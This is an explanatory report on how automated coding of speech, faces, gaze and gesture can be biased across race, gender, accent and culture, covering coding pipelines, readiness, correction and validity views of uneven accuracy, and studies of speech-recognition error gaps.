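# Bias in automated coding of speech, faces, gaze and gesture, and what it does to research on human behaviour

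## How recordings of people are turned into research data

Automated coding uses a classifier instead of a trained person to label behaviour in a recording. A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to assign a label or score to new recordings, such as whether a stretch of sound is speech, a sentence is a question or a face is smiling. Psychologists, education researchers and organisational researchers use classifiers to study more behaviour than they could label by hand. Classifiers make mistakes, and some make more mistakes on people of a particular race, accent, age, sex or culture. For instance, facial recognition software tends to be less accurate for Black people than for White people, as Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness*.

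Errors in automated coding harm job applicants when a company uses it for screening, and in research they distort the findings. A study that compares how much men and women talk, or how often native and non-native speakers agree with each other, may report a difference that the classifier created, or miss one that exists. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and how far they can correct it, and much of the disagreement depends on how recordings are processed before the statistical analysis.

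### One meeting, coded by hand

A group-interaction study records people talking or working together and codes what each of them does, moment by moment. Lehmann-Willenbrock, Hung and Keyton (2017), in *New Frontiers in Analyzing Dynamic Group Interactions*, print part of one such record, from a team meeting that lasted an hour. Seven minutes in, speaker A blames management for a problem and criticises a supervisor. Speaker E joins in and complains that nobody takes responsibility, speaker D says "Yup", and E carries on complaining. Human coders marked where each statement began and ended, noted who made it, and gave it a code. Adding up those 22 seconds by speaker produces the start of a data table:

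| Speaker | Speaking time | Turns | Criticising | Complaining | Providing support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 seconds | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 10 seconds | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 1 second | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Even this requires a judgement. E has two turns if D's "Yup" counts as a turn, but one long turn if it is only a listener's signal.

The codes come from the act4teams scheme. *Using State Space Grids for Modeling Temporal Team Dynamics* explains that coders give each complete thought, usually a sentence, one of 43 codes. Researchers often merge these into broader types, such as problem-focused, action-oriented or counterproductive statements. *Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity* uses a coarser scheme, the 12 categories of Bales' Interaction Process Analysis, along with rules for dividing speech into units. Under these rules, "Yes, that makes sense, and what should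 we do next?" counts as two units, an agreement and a request for suggestions.

Researchers also want to know who interrupts whom, who smiles, who looks at whom and who nods. Some measures combine several of these behaviours. *Nonverbal Social Sensing* (Renier, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) gives visual dominance as one example. It is the percentage of their speaking time that a person spends looking at a partner, divided by the percentage of their listening time spent doing so. To compute it, a coder has to track both gaze and speech for the whole recording.

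Lehmann-Willenbrock, Hung and Keyton put the average meeting at 1,003 verbal behaviours, which take about 7 hours of intense coding. *Modeling Temporal Interaction Dynamics in Organizational Settings* suggests about 30 meetings for a typical team-level question, so coding the words alone would take some 210 hours. Facial expressions and gestures add many more. Usually a second person also codes part of the material independently, and the researchers report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance). The coders of the meeting above reached .81. Because coding takes so long, researchers tend to code only the behaviours that their hypothesis needs and the camera recorded.

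### The automated pipeline

Automated coding replaces most of the hours people spend coding by hand with a chain of programs. Each program uses the previous one's output without checking it, so early mistakes carry through to later steps.

The first step is to pick out each person in the recording. For their case study in *A Multimodal Social Signal Processing Approach to Team Interactions*, Lehmann-Willenbrock and Hung (2024) recorded 25 project meetings at a Dutch software company, with a camera facing each seat, a headset microphone for each person and a badge that measured body movement. Only 14 meetings yielded complete data from every source. People are harder to pick out in classroom recordings. Hur, Palaguachi and colleagues, in *A Framework for Considering Exploration, Interpretation, and Confirmation During Data Analysis*, worked from 15 videos of mathematics lessons, each about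 90 minutes long. They ran a program called OpenPose, which estimates the position of 25 points on each visible body in each frame. OpenPose does not link a person's body in one frame to the same person's body in the next, so a second program linked the closest matches, and the researchers drew a box around each group of students to exclude everyone else. For audio, the equivalent step is voice activity detection, which separates speech from silence and noise.

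The next step is speaker diarization, which automatically divides a recording by who is speaking. Some researchers avoid most of the difficulty of telling speakers apart by giving each person a microphone. Garces, Fernandez-Nieto and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scalable LLM-based Coding of Dialogue in Healthcare Simulation*, a study of nursing students handling simulated emergencies in teams of four. A single recorder in the middle of a classroom table is cheaper and less intrusive, but it also picks up speech from the next table.

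A speech recogniser then turns the sound into text. Its quality is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of words wrongly substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. Garces and colleagues transcribed 811 utterances by hand and found that the recogniser Whisper had a word error rate of 0.089, or about nine errors per hundred words. In Hur and colleagues' classroom recordings, Whisper sometimes produced "Yeah." hundreds of times in a row, and they switched to a version that removes stretches without speech before transcribing.

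Researchers who need more than words extract features, which are numbers that summarise the signal. Lehmann-Willenbrock and Hung computed 720 features for every two-minute segment of a meeting. The features included the loudness and pitch of voices, the speed of talk and the amount of movement, and most measured how closely one person's behaviour resembled another's.

Coding starts only at this point, and researchers can do it in several ways. One is to write a rule. Hur and colleagues' program recorded a visit by the teacher whenever one head in the box stood well above the others, and close to them, for at least ten seconds. Another is to train a classifier on hand-coded examples. A third is to give a large language model the coding instructions without any training examples. *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (2025) contrasts this method with the traditional one. Garces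 and colleagues used it to sort 11,647 transcribed utterances into six types of statement, such as handing over a patient, asking a question or calling for help. Larger batches of utterances made the work faster but the codes worse.

The last step is to add up the coded data. Some totals are for one person, like the speaking times in the table above, and others are for a pair. The researcher must decide how to combine the pair totals to describe a whole group. A team of four contains six pairs and a team of eight contains 28. Lehmann-Willenbrock and Hung kept the minimum, median, maximum and standard deviation of the pair values for each meeting segment.

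The newest systems combine many of these steps in one model that accepts text, images and sound, but the researcher still has to choose the input. Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026), in *What Does the Model See?*, gave six such models the same coding instructions and varied only the form in which they received the same videos. On seven codes for news videos, three models agreed better with human coders when they received extracted text, and three when they received the video itself.

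### Movements, words and inferences

Some codes describe what a body did or what a person said, which Renier and colleagues call the unit level. The Facial Action Coding System, the best-known scheme for faces, works at this level. It divides expressions into action units, each a visible movement of facial muscles, such as the raising of the lip corners. Other codes, such as friendly, engaged, dominant and confused, are inferences about what the behaviour meant.

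Inferences need more interpretation because the same movement can mean different things. A smile may express pleasure, signal goodwill or assert status, and the coder can tell which only from the situation. Two careful coders will therefore agree more readily that the lip corners rose than that the person was being friendly. The same pattern appeared when Hur and colleagues compared a language model with human judgement on 200 passages of classroom talk. Agreement was higher on whether a passage contained an explicit question (kappa = .78) than on whether students might be confused (kappa = .53).

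Researchers can automate inferences about people in two ways. A program can first measure smiles, nods and glances, then learn which combinations go with a rating of friendliness. Alternatively, a deep-learning model can predict the rating directly from the video. The direct method saves researchers from choosing which behaviours to measure, but it hides what the rating is based on. Renier and colleagues ask whether a model that rates someone as dominant is responding to how loudly the person talks or to their gender or skin colour, and with the direct method there is no sure way to find out.

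### Training and testing

A classifier learns from reference labels, which are usually made by people and are treated as correct when it is trained or tested. Computer scientists often call them ground truth, though the term overstates their reliability. To build a nod detector, researchers have several people watch the same videos and judge independently which head movements are nods. The researchers check that these judges agree, and a learning program then searches for patterns in the images that reproduce their judgements. Tay, Woo and colleagues stress in *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias* that if the labels are fallible, the predictions will be too.

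A classifier must be tested on recordings it was not trained on. Lehmann-Willenbrock and Hung split their meetings into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated until each part had served as the test. They kept all the segments of a meeting in the same part, because training on half of a conversation and testing on the other half would overstate the classifier's performance.

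Two numbers describe how accurately a classifier applies a yes-or-no code. Sensitivity is the share of real occurrences of a behaviour that the classifier detects, and specificity is the share of cases without the behaviour that it leaves unlabelled. Suppose coders find 50 nods and 950 other head movements in a meeting. A detector that catches 40 of the nods has a sensitivity of 80 per cent. If it also mistakes 95 of the other movements for nods, its specificity is 90 per cent, but it reports 135 nods instead of 50. When a behaviour is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false detections than correct ones.

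Results on real recordings are often modest. In Hur and colleagues' videos, a human coder found 20 visits by a teacher to a group, and the program detected 11 of them, a sensitivity of 55 per cent. Lehmann-Willenbrock and Hung used a movement-based classifier to try to distinguish moments of high social cohesion (friendly, supportive talk) from moments of low cohesion. Given one moment of each kind, it ranked the pair correctly about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

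### Two ways of being biased

Tay and colleagues distinguish two forms of measurement bias in a trained classifier. Accuracy bias means that the classifier is right less often for one group than for another. Score bias means that people with the same reference label get systematically different scores depending on their group. A classifier can have one without the other. In the invented example below, two classifiers each rate the friendliness of ten people from 1 to 7, and human coders have given all ten a 4.

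| Classifier | Group | Scores for five people | Average score | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (accuracy bias) | 1 | 4, 4, 4, 3, 5 | 4.0 | 3 of 5 |
| A (accuracy bias) | 2 | 2, 6, 4, 1, 7 | 4.0 | 1 of 5 |
| B (score bias) | 1 | 5, 5, 4, 4, 5 | 4.6 | 2 of 5 |
| B (score bias) | 2 | 3, 3, 4, 4, 3 | 3.4 | 2 of 5 |

Classifier A gets the average right in both groups, but its scores for individuals in Group 2 are nearly useless. Classifier B is equally accurate for everyone but makes Group 1 look friendlier by more than a point. With yes-or-no codes, the two forms of bias usually occur together. For example, a smile detector with a sensitivity of 90 per cent for one group and 70 per cent for another is wrong more often about the second group and also makes its members look less cheerful. The effect of such errors on a study's conclusions depends on how they are related to the variables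 it analyses.

A difference between group averages is not in itself bias, because the groups may really differ. Booth and colleagues use the example of height, where an instrument that shows men to be taller on average is working properly. A classifier can also be biased when group averages are equal. If it exaggerates the differences within one group, scoring the friendliest members too high and the least friendly too low, the errors can cancel and leave that group's average unchanged.

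### Where bias can enter

The obvious first check for bias is who appears in the training recordings. Renier and colleagues warn that a friendliness classifier trained mainly on men from an individualistic culture may misjudge women, or people from a collectivistic culture. They also cite a study in which emotion recognisers trained on adults were biased when applied to younger people. Companies that sell ready-made inference systems typically do not disclose what they trained them on, so buyers cannot make this check. Language models are trained on text that no social scientist chose. *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* warns that internet text represents some populations far better than others, and that a model trained on it may interpret dominant ways of speaking better than minority dialects or culturally specific styles.

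The people who made the labels matter as much, because a classifier learns to reproduce their judgements, including their prejudices. The risk is greater when the labels record inferences about a person than when they record movements. Booth and colleagues describe an experiment with mock job interviews in which the automated assessment often rated men substantially higher than women on professional and social skills. The experimenters suspected that the labellers had relied on gender stereotypes.

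Recording conditions can bias data before any classifier runs. A nod detector trained on people who face the camera will do worse on people filmed from the side. In Hur and colleagues' lessons, the program missed nine of 20 teacher visits to students. The teacher stood outside the box in three of these and was crouching or hidden from view in four, while the other two had no visible cause. The program found five of seven visits for one teacher and six of thirteen for the other two combined. Those counts are too small to rank the teachers, but a teacher who habitually crouches beside students would appear in the data to visit them seldom. Equipment can also vary with social position. Booth and colleagues note that the connection quality of video calls varies with income.

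Features carry earlier errors forward and can add new ones. Booth and colleagues built an assessment of 511 students' video interviews from roughly 7,900 features, about 7,500 of which came from automatic transcripts. If a speech recogniser mishears one accent more than another, nearly all the inputs to such a system will be less accurate for speakers with that accent. Pitch features can add a new error. Men's voices generally vibrate at 85 to 155 cycles per second and women's at 165 to 255, so a measure of how alike two people sound starts from a different baseline for a man and a woman than for two men, unless the researcher first adjusts for each speaker's normal pitch.

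Finally, someone tests the classifier on a benchmark to decide whether it is good enough. An average score can hide large differences between groups. If a test set holds nine speakers of one dialect for every speaker of another, a classifier that is right 92 per cent of the time for the first and 72 per cent for the second scores 90 per cent overall. Benchmarks can also be easier than the real task. Lehmann-Willenbrock and Hung labelled only the top and bottom quarters of their meeting segments as high and low in cohesion, a common practice that leaves out the ambiguous middle a researcher would have to code. Agreement with human coders, the usual test, may also be a poor guide to whether the resulting statistics are right. When Pipal and colleagues used each model's most accurate practical input to estimate how common a feature was in a set of videos, 45 per cent of the estimates still missed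 the human-coded figure by more than ten percentage points.

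## Three views of what uneven accuracy means for research

Researchers who work with automated coding agree that classifiers make more mistakes on some people than on others, but they disagree about what sort of problem this is.

On the readiness view, a classifier is fit for research wherever someone has tested it and found it accurate, and gaps between groups come mainly from narrow training data, which developers can broaden. On the correction view, a classifier is an imperfect instrument like any other, so each study should measure its errors and allow for them in the analysis. On the validity view, some labels are unsound whatever the error rate. If people scowl for many reasons, and often do not scowl when angry, a program that finds every scowl still does not measure anger.

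### The readiness view

Hand coding keeps studies small because a trained person can need an hour or more to code the action units in one minute of video. A classifier removes that limit. Renier and colleagues describe a study by McDuff, Girard and el Kaliouby that used a classifier to detect smiles and furrowed brows in 740,984 people from 12 countries. Even watching one minute of video per person would have taken more than 12,000 hours. The study found that people in individualist cultures furrowed their brows more than people in collectivist ones, and that women smiled more than men in both.

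Classifiers also apply the same rule to every frame, whereas human coders tire and their standards drift over months of work. Renier and colleagues add that a running algorithm does not code a behaviour differently because a woman rather than a man showed it, as a human coder might. They also expect results to become easier to compare, because researchers have no common codebook for nonverbal behaviour. One laboratory may count smiles while another times them or rates how much a person smiles on a scale from 1 to 5. But applying the same rule to everyone does not guarantee equal accuracy, since the rule can fit some faces better than others.

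The case therefore depends on tests with real conversations. Girard, Cohn and colleagues (2015), in *Spontaneous facial expression in unscripted social interactions can be measured automatically*, compared a classifier with human coders on unscripted conversations in groups of three strangers. With few exceptions, they found only small differences in accuracy by gender or ethnicity, and they concluded that automated coding of facial movements had "progressed sufficiently" for observational research. But only about a dozen of their 80 participants were not White, too few to rule out a moderate gap by ethnicity.

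Girard's AffCom lab at the University of Kansas has since tested how well 24 open-weight language models, which researchers can run on their own computers, judge sentiment in speech. The lab used 193 personal stories from 49 members of the public and 292 audio diaries from 64 psychiatric outpatients. The models often beat individual human raters, and errors in the automatic transcripts did not significantly reduce their accuracy. The lab also found several gaps between groups. The best models had lower sensitivity for women among the members of the public, and lower precision for Black speakers among the outpatients (a smaller share of their detections was correct). They were also miscalibrated in some subgroups, meaning that their confidence in a label did not match how often the label was right.

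Those who favour automated coding tend to trace such gaps to the people developers recruit. In *Computational Analysis of Expressive Behavior in Clinical Assessment*, a review of automated measures of behaviour in mental health research, Girard, Yermol and colleagues (2025) note that samples often come from universities and city clinics in rich countries, and that developers typically train language models on English. They want large shared datasets that cover many groups and recording conditions, with accuracy compared across them. As a precedent they cite the Audio/Visual Emotion Challenge, a competition that gives every team the same task and scoring method. Miscalibration may be easier to fix, because developers can often adjust a finished model's scores with a modest labelled sample instead of retraining it. Cohn, a co-author of the review, discloses that he is chief scientist of Deliberate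 AI, a company with interests in this field.

More varied training data will not close every gap, because it cannot recover information missing from a recording, such as a smile hidden behind a hand. The same review warns that recordings of young children, older adults and people with disabilities may more often have hidden faces, poor sound or other flaws.

### The correction view

TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, assume that every classifier makes errors and argue that even very accurate ones can mislead. Their example is Perspective, a program that rates online comments for toxicity. They ran it on 448,000 hand-labelled comments from news sites. Perspective was right 92 per cent of the time, but it was more likely to call a harmless comment toxic if the comment disclosed someone's race or ethnicity. The correlation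 between error and disclosure was only about 0.12.

That was enough to change the results. TeBlunthuis and colleagues asked how a comment's toxicity depended on its number of likes and on whether it disclosed an identity. With Perspective's labels, comments with more likes were slightly less toxic. With the human labels, the researchers could detect no such relationship. In a second analysis of the same comments, Perspective's errors hid a direct link between likes and identity disclosure. The first analysis shows that classifier errors can create an apparent relationship, contrary to the common assumption among researchers that errors only weaken real ones. A relationship found with a classifier is therefore not automatically trustworthy. Perspective codes text, but a smile detector that fails more often on one group could distort a study of meetings in the same way.

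Publishing a classifier's accuracy does not correct the bias its mistakes can cause in an analysis. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that had used text classifiers. In 85 per cent of them the researchers reported performance figures such as precision, but in only 19 per cent did they say that the classifier's mistakes might introduce measurement error, and in one study they corrected for it. TeBlunthuis and colleagues call reporting accuracy without correcting for errors a "transparency ritual". They recommend using the hand-coded sample to estimate how the classifier errs and then adjusting the analysis. In their simulations this worked even with classifiers that most researchers would reject as too inaccurate.

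Unlike supporters of the readiness view, they therefore expect progress to come less from better classifiers than from careful human coding and statistical models of error. They are also cautious about automating at all, and first recommend coding a sample by hand to see whether it answers the research question. If it does, the study does not need a classifier; otherwise, the researchers can use the sample to train or correct one.

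Psychologists who specialise in measurement reach a similar position from the theory of testing. Booth and colleagues count an error as bias only if it affects groups differently. An error that raises everyone's score by the same amount makes an assessment inaccurate but not biased. They trace bias to contamination, where a score reflects something irrelevant to the quality it is meant to measure, and deficiency, where it leaves out something relevant. A program trained only on White people to judge job candidates by tone of voice and nonverbal behaviour would have both faults. It would miss the ways other candidates show competence, and it would apply to them patterns that hold only for White candidates.

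Booth and colleagues particularly emphasise the labels. They want researchers to train coders to a common standard, recruit a diverse panel, monitor how well its members agree and remove unreliable ones. Without these steps, testing a classifier against the labels can miss bias, because a classifier that has learned the coders' prejudices will match their labels.

Booth and colleagues conclude that American employment law prevents hiring software from taking account of skin colour, even to compensate for its poorer performance on darker skin. Social scientists analysing a finished set of recordings are not making hiring decisions, so they can include race in their model of the classifier's errors.

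All of this depends on the hand-coded labels being right. TeBlunthuis and colleagues assume this provisionally and acknowledge that it will not always hold. They also leave open how much hand coding a study needs and how often classifier errors have changed published findings.

### The validity view

Statistical correction brings a classifier's results closer to what human coders would have found, but it does not help if the coders' own label is wrong about the people in the recording.

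Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) raise this problem for faces in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They review research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and challenge what they call the common view, that each of these emotions has a distinctive pattern of facial movements from which an observer can tell what a person feels. Software companies have relied on this idea. The paper quotes Microsoft's claim, in a description of its emotion recogniser, that emotions are "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions".

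Barrett and colleagues identify three weaknesses in the evidence that facial movements reveal emotion. The movements have limited reliability, because people who feel the same thing do not consistently move their faces in the same way. An angry person may scowl, but may also smile, laugh or stare, depending on the situation. The movements also lack specificity, because a scowl can come from confusion or concentration as well as anger. Finally, researchers have not adequately documented how culture and context change the pattern, so findings from one setting may not generalise to another. Barrett and colleagues accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but argue that the connection is too loose to tell a researcher what a particular person feels.

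Equal accuracy does not answer this objection. Suppose a study records 100 moments of anger in each of two groups, with members of one group scowling in 40 of them and members of the other in 20. A detector finds every scowl in both groups and never reports one that did not happen. If the researchers treat scowls as anger, they will conclude that the first group was angry twice as often. Neither more varied training data nor a hand-coded sample of scowls would correct this, because the detector made no mistakes and the error comes from inferring anger from scowls.

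Supporters of the basic-emotion approach would explain the difference between these groups another way. They hold that each emotion has a core pattern, or prototype, and that people depart from it for other reasons, such as suppressing a feeling or following local norms about which feelings to show. If so, a researcher who knew the norms could in principle allow for them and still infer the emotion. Other theorists think that people move their faces to suit their circumstances, so the variation is part of the expression itself and there is no standard pattern to recover. Few if any emotion scientists believe that every instance of anger looks alike, so the dispute is about how much expressions vary and why.

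Barrett and colleagues' argument is about inferring emotion from faces. It is not an objection to a study that only counts smiles, and claims about tone of voice need their own evidence. But the reasoning applies to any inferred label. A researcher who treats looking at the speaker as attention, or a quiet voice as lack of confidence, has to show that the behaviour has that meaning in every group compared. Psychologists use the term measurement invariance when a score has the same meaning in each group.

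### Where the views meet

All sides accept that flawed labels produce flawed classifiers. In their 2025 review, Girard and colleagues call for consensus ratings and labels checked against several sources. The sides agree too that a classifier may fail outside the setting it was developed in. TeBlunthuis and colleagues note that Perspective, built for social media comments, performs much worse on news. All sides also accept the coding of visible facial movements. Cohn, a co-author of the 2015 test, advised Barrett and colleagues on how closely human coders of action units should agree.

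The 2025 review and Barrett and colleagues both say that people in different communities express emotion differently. Girard and colleagues see this as a reason to collect more varied data and test classifiers on each group, while Barrett and colleagues see it as a reason to doubt that a facial pattern can identify an emotion at all.

Each view can also be right about a different measure, or about a different use of the same measure. In the 12-country study, the classifier detected two visible movements, the kind of task where the readiness view is strongest. But comparing countries requires the classifier to work about equally well in each. If it missed more furrowed brows in collectivist cultures, those errors could have produced some of the reported difference. Researchers could check this by hand-coding videos from every country, and use the same videos to correct the totals. If they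 then described furrowed brows as anger, Barrett and colleagues' objection would apply even if the totals were accurate.

The same holds within a single study of meetings. Speaking time has a fairly clear right answer, so the main concern is whether the software measures it equally well for everyone. "Tension" has no such answer, so researchers have to establish what the label means in each group before an accuracy figure is of much use. Measuring and correcting errors against an unsound label only makes the software reproduce that label more faithfully.

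### The questions that divide them

1. How large are the gaps between groups, and are they closing? The readiness view predicts that they will shrink as training data become more varied. Gaps that persist in newer systems with much broader data would suggest causes that more data cannot remove.

2. Do uneven errors change what studies find? TeBlunthuis and colleagues showed that they can, in one large set of comments, and called for researchers to reanalyse past studies to learn how much it matters in practice. If most findings survive correction, the readiness view is safer than its critics suggest.

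3. Are human coders any fairer? Both the readiness and correction views use people's judgements as the standard. If coders are biased against the same groups as the classifier, a comparison between the two will understate the problem, and a correction will carry the coders' bias into the results.

4. Does an expression mean the same thing everywhere? If emotions have a common core that local norms modify, better data and local labels may be enough to measure them. If the connection between face and feeling varies as much as Barrett and colleagues believe, researchers should report the movements and stop short of naming the emotion.

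5. Can a hand-coded sample repair the damage? The correction methods need enough hand-coded examples to show how the classifier errs on each group. A study of 30 meetings may include only a handful of people from the group for which the classifier works worst.

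## Speech recognition errors by race, accent and dialect, and whether the gap is closing

Speech recognition is a good test of the readiness view, which predicts that gaps between groups will shrink as developers train on broader data. Recognisers have become far more accurate for nearly everyone since 2020, but in most tests the gaps remain. Some have narrowed a good deal in the newest models, and others have hardly changed.

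### Counting the errors

To calculate a word error rate, a program lines up the recogniser's transcript with a hand-made one, word by word, and counts the substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (extra words).

Suppose someone in a meeting says "Maybe we should ask the night shift before we change the schedule", and the recogniser produces "We should ask the night shift before we changed the whole schedule". It has deleted "maybe", substituted "changed" for "change" and inserted "whole". Three errors in 12 spoken words give a word error rate of 25 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent if the recogniser inserts enough words.

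Every error counts equally. The error here leaves the meaning intact but loses the one word a researcher needs to code how tentatively people make suggestions.

### The 2020 audit

The usual starting point is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), in which Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested five commercial recognisers, from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, on interviews that linguists had already recorded and transcribed. The interviews with Black speakers were the part of the Corpus of Regional African American Language recorded in Princeville, a small rural town in North Carolina, Washington DC and Rochester, New York. The White speakers came from Sacramento and Humboldt County in California. The team kept clips of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke, and matched the two sets by age, gender and length. That left 2,141 clips from 73 Black speakers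 and 2,141 from 42 White speakers, 19.8 hours in all.

The average word error rate was 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for White speakers. All five products made more errors for Black speakers. Microsoft's, the most accurate, had error rates of 27 per cent for Black speakers and 15 per cent for White speakers, while Apple's, the least accurate, had rates of 45 and 23 per cent. The average rate was highest for Black men, at 41 per cent, followed by Black women at 30, White men at 21 and White women at 17. These averages understate the problem for anyone who needs a usable transcript, because the recognisers made more than one error for every two words in 23 per cent of the Black speakers' clips, compared with 1.6 per cent of the White speakers' clips.

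Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause. Speech recognisers at the time had an acoustic model, which matched sounds to likely words, and a language model, which estimated which words were likely to come next. Missing words could not explain the gap, because each product's vocabulary included 98 to 99 per cent of the words each group said. The Black speakers' word order did not look harder to predict either. Publicly available language models, used in place of the companies' own, predicted their sentences slightly better on average, perhaps because those speakers used fewer different words.

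Koenecke and colleagues' most direct test used 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black and a White speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. Averaged over the five products, the error rate was about 19 per cent for Black speakers and 10 per cent for White speakers. Error rates were lower for both groups on such short, common phrases, but the ratio stayed at about two to one. Since the words were identical, the researchers concluded that the gap came from how the recognisers handled pronunciation, rhythm and pitch, probably because developers had trained them on too little Black speech.

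Comparing recognisers on identical phrases can show that pronunciation affects errors, but not whether grammar does too, because the wording is the same for every speaker. African American English, a rule-governed dialect that many but not all Black Americans speak, allows a speaker to leave out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, compared the effect of this omission with that of shortening final consonants, which turns "test" into "tes". They ran five recognisers on 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers. The missing verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance more than the shortened consonant did. The shortened consonant mainly caused errors in the word it occurred in, and its effect on the overall rate was significant for only one recogniser.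 When an utterance had both features, their effects added up without amplifying each other, though the data could not rule out a moderate interaction.

The two results are compatible. The 150 clips that a linguist coded for the 2020 audit averaged 3.5 dialect features of pronunciation and only 0.5 of grammar. A missing "is" may cause more errors each time it occurs, while pronunciation causes more in total. However, Mojarad and Tang tested only one feature of each type, so it is not yet known how general this is.

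### Was it the tape recorder?

The audit's recordings differed in equipment as well as in the speaker's race. The Princeville interviews were on cassette tape, while the other sites used digital recorders. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledged this but thought it unlikely to affect their main results.

Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, ran Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, on seven parts of the same African American corpus. On separate utterances, its error rate was 25 to 27 per cent for the two sites in Georgia and 56 per cent for Princeville. On 316 utterances from a documentary film that interviewed Princeville residents using professional equipment, its error rate was 29 per cent. A recording's place of origin determines both the dialect and the microphone, so a comparison between places mixes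 their effects, a problem Li and colleagues call "confounding by provenance".

This is a weakness in the corpus, but it explains less of the 2020 gap than the Princeville figures suggest. Li and colleagues tested no White speakers, so they could not estimate how much of a racial gap equipment accounts for. Princeville supplied only 21 of the audit's 73 Black speakers. The audit's Washington interviews were recorded digitally in 2016, and their median error rate was still 31 per cent, against 18 in Sacramento and 15 in Humboldt. Rochester's interviews were also digital, and their rate was 20 per cent, close to the California sites. Dialect may explain this, since the linguist's coding showed that speakers in Rochester used the fewest features of African American English per word and those in Princeville the most.

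The film is not a clean comparison either, because people may speak more carefully for a documentary. Li and colleagues say that future work should look at speaking style. They also found that Princeville's language was itself unusual, since text-prediction models trained on the other sites did worst on it. Tape recordings did not always have high error rates. On complete interviews, Whisper's error rate was 22 per cent for Washington tapes from the 1960s, 21 per cent for recent digital recordings from Atlanta, and 27 per cent for interviews on New York's Lower East Side, where the interviewers used digital equipment but gave the interviewee no separate microphone.

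A study that compares two schools or two companies can easily have the same confound. If one site uses headsets and the other a single recorder on the table, an apparent difference in how much people talk may come from the equipment.

### Same words, same conditions

The best reply to the confounding argument is to hold the recording conditions steady. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, came close to that. They used a corpus of English from the Pacific Northwest, in which linguists recorded long-term residents of one region to a consistent standard. Sixteen native speakers of English read the same word list, with each word inside the sentence "write ___ today". Four were White, four Black, four ChicanX (of Mexican descent) and four Yakama, members of a Native American people in Washington State. Word error rates for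 the four commercial systems, in the versions available in 2022, were:

| System | White | Black | Yakama | ChicanX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 23% | 21% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 23% | 35% |
| Average | 15% | 20% | 21% | 23% |

Gaps appear even when region, wording and recording are the same. They are smaller than in the 2020 audit, though reading a word list aloud brings out fewer dialect features than conversation does. They also vary by product. IBM's system had no gap between Black and White speakers but a very large one for ChicanX speakers. With four people in each group, one unusual voice could move any of these figures by several points.

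The gap is better established than its cause. Scott and colleagues trace it to how speakers pronounce particular vowels, such as whether "caught" and "cot" sound different, but their evidence is thin. Each of the three features they highlight coincided with fewer than ten errors in any group on any system, out of totals of 593 to 3,889.

A much larger test controls the wording but not the phones or the rooms. Fair-Speech, a collection from Meta, contains about 26,500 utterances by people in the United States who all read from the same set of prompts on mobile devices. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, ran nine open models on it, and also on Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud and label with their own accent. The nine ranged from an early system with no language model to new ones built around a large language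 model. All nine made the most errors on Black speakers. Word error rates for five of them were:

| Recogniser | White speakers | Black speakers | Gap in points | US accent | Indian accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large (2020) | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 | 16.4% | 25.2% |
| Whisper-small (2022) | 10.5% | 18.6% | 8.1 | 11.5% | 17.6% |
| Whisper-large-v3 (2023) | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 | 7.5% | 19.0% |
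| Canary-Qwen-2.5B (2025) | 4.9% | 11.7% | 6.8 | 5.8% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (2026) | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 5.8% | 7.8% |

The first three columns of figures come from Fair-Speech and the last two from Common Voice.

Whether the racial gap is closing depends on how one measures it. Between the oldest and newest models in the table, the gap in error rates fell from 15 percentage points to 6. But the oldest model made 1.6 times as many errors on Black speakers as on White speakers, and the newest makes three times as many, because errors fell by a larger proportion for White speakers. Ginjala and colleagues recommend publishing both figures. For a study that compares how many words people contribute, the difference in points matters more, because it is closer to what shifts one person's total relative to another's.

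In the Fair-Speech collection, Whisper-large-v3 had similar error rates for Black and White speakers, but largely because it did unusually badly on White speakers. Its error rate was 5.6 per cent for Hispanic speakers and 3.3 per cent for Asian speakers. Something other than dialect must separate the groups, possibly age, region or phone.

The new models are clearly better at handling accents. Qwen3-ASR's error rate for Indian-accented speakers was only two percentage points above its rate for Americans, compared with a gap of more than 11 points for Whisper-large-v3. That advantage shrank with background noise, which is common in classrooms. When Ginjala and colleagues added a moderate amount, Qwen3-ASR's error rate rose from 7.8 to 11.3 per cent on Indian accents but fell slightly, from 4.6 to 3.9 per cent, on Canadian accents.

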